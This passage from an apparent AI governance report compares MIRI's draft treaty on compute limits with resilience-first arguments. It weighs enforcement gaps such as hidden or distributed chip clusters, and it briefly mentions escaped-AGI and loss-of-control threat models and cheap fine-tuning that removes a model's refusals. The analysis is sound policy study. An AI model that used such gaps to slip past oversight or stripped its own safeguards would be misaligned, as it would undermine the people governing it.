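The most detailed plan for wide coverage comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its draft treaty would start with the United States and China, then use incentives or pressure to bring in nearly every other country.

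It limits the computation that a training run may use. The right-hand column applies the limits to models from earlier in this report:

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Training a 32-billion-weight model on 4 billion tokens of another model's answers |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed methods | GPT-3, Covenant-72B |
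| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine | DeepSeek-V3, the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 |
| Further training of an older model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 was probably close to this limit |

Other treaty proposals set similar compute limits but would let one international laboratory exceed them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists one that reserves models above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and another that sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP.

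To enforce the limits, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, they would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. This explains the choice of 16, because an undeclared cluster could easily do a run that needs no approval but would take years to do a banned one.

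The treaty therefore reaches almost every state and many companies and universities, but hardly any private individuals. Scher and colleagues want to keep it that way, because they doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and say that trying would be morally undesirable. But if better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold a year, inspectors would have to shrink the cluster limit at the same rate. The limit would fall from 16 chips to one in two and a half years, and after that it would have to cover home computers.

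So they would also have the treaty ban research that makes general AI more capable or that would undermine inspection. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. The ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because research doesn't reveal itself through heavy power use or a warehouse of chips, but without it the limits on computing would soon be out of date.

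The limits may already be becoming looser as training methods improve. The team chose 10^24 FLOP with the methods of August 2025 in mind. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of that size in December 2026 would match one of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP using the older methods, roughly what DeepSeek-R1 took. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, it would match one of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the scale of GPT-4's training.

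Hidden chips are another problem, and Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. If inspectors found 99.9% of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, the missing 0.1%, if connected, could finish a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in under a day and one of 10^26 in about 75 days. Hiding all of those chips in one place would be difficult, because the team thinks intelligence agencies can probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100s. Clusters below 100 are much harder to find. A hundred undeclared clusters of 16 chips each, training together over the internet, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they lost no efficiency. The treaty would count them as one illegal cluster, but inspectors would have to find them before they could enforce it.

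The draft does little about the misuse of existing models. It concedes that nobody can stop people from using published weights, and aims only to prevent large changes to them. An attacker who spends $100 on fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals stays far below every limit. This gap is deliberate, because the treaty is mainly about loss of control.

That is also why its writers reject waiting for better evidence. Once somebody has trained a system that can cause a catastrophe just by running, the rules have to control running such systems as well as training them, which is far more intrusive than controlling training alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

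Such a treaty would also have drawbacks, several of which the draft lists. People would lose the benefits of better AI, possibly for decades, and governments would gain powers over research that they could abuse. The draft argues in reply that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. That reply depends on the claim that superintelligence is near and hard to control, which the draft mostly assumes. The draft also acknowledges that neither government currently wants such a treaty.

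### Resilience first

Toner accepts that AI will make mass-casualty attacks easier and that some people will try them, but she objects to blocking access indefinitely. A rule about the frontier covers only the largest and most expensive systems, which stay few, while a rule about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, has to cover every system with that ability, even as it becomes cheap.

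She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. In the formula, N rises until the required c is unachievable, so the remaining option is to lower s during the adaptation buffer.

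Toner sees a use for some restrictions, including delays to open releases and export controls. Export controls can limit how many companies build the largest clusters, but they can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement. She reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent the spread of dangerous models forever. That reading seems too strong, since they say themselves that nonproliferation only buys time. The two sides mostly disagree about how much time it can buy and how much it would burden everyone else.

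Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology", are more sceptical of restrictions. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they estimate that nonproliferation would delay the spread of AI capabilities by a few months at most. They also call it brittle, because one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared. Restrictions therefore carry the risk of shared failure, whereas a thousand hospitals with separate backups will not all fail on the day that someone publishes a model's weights.

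Kapoor and Narayanan's historical example is software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have been far better than unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were painful, and that teenagers once knocked major shopping sites offline. The comparison is also imperfect because the old tools mostly found flaws, while a model like GLM-5.3 can also build the attack.

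They set a high bar for what they call extraordinary interventions, and they worry that each one will make the next easier. A measure is more extraordinary if it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 did at least the first two.

Relying on resilience alone, with no coverage, would require s to fall from 0.1 to 0.001 if there were a million actors and p were one in a million. If p were 0.001, s would have to fall to one in a million, which no defence is likely to achieve. Defences would also have to lower s for every kind of attack. Suppose cyberattacks and engineered pathogens each make up half of the risk. Cutting the risk from cyberattacks a hundredfold, while leaving the risk from pathogens unchanged, would reduce the total by slightly less than half. *AI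 Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic about defensive technology for this reason, and Scher and colleagues add that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may succeed first.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can act on those without controlling AI. This is their best point about biology, but one of their main examples, screening orders for synthetic DNA, works well only if nearly every supplier does it. The resilience position therefore also needs near-universal rules in places, though those rules would cover a few hundred companies that sell DNA instead of millions of people who use models.

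They also explain why governments have done so little to build resilience. Protecting schools, hospitals and power grids takes money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can act alone to restrict an AI company. This is a fair explanation of why restrictions are tempting, but it also weakens their proposal, because s may not fall in time if governments are bad at building resilience.

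### What each position depends on

| Position | What has to be true | Danger it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Heim and Pilz | The largest developers reach new dangers first, and N stays small long enough to prepare | Both |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Controls keep N small among terrorists, and deterrence keeps p low among states | Misuse and escaped agents, with deterrence for self-improving AI |
| Bostrom | N is large, p never reaches zero, and s stays high | Mostly misuse |
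| Byrnes | s is high for an escaped AGI, even with good AGIs defending | Loss of control |
| Scher and colleagues | Dangerous training still needs many chips, and the rules start before anyone builds such a system | Mainly loss of control |
| Toner | s can fall during the time before N grows | Misuse only |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | N grows within months whatever governments do, p is low, and s can fall in every important field | Misuse |

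Some of these positions are compatible because they concern different dangers. Toner, whose argument covers only misuse, thinks some advocates of nonproliferation talk about terrorists when they are really worried about an AI takeover. Someone could accept her view of hackers and still support a treaty on the largest training runs.

The sharper conflict is over when to act. A government can start by overseeing a few developers and add wider rules as N grows, but this works only for abilities that nobody has published yet. Adding the wider rules early restricts millions of people based on values of p and s that nobody has measured, but once the weights are public, the rules have to deal with everyone who kept a copy.
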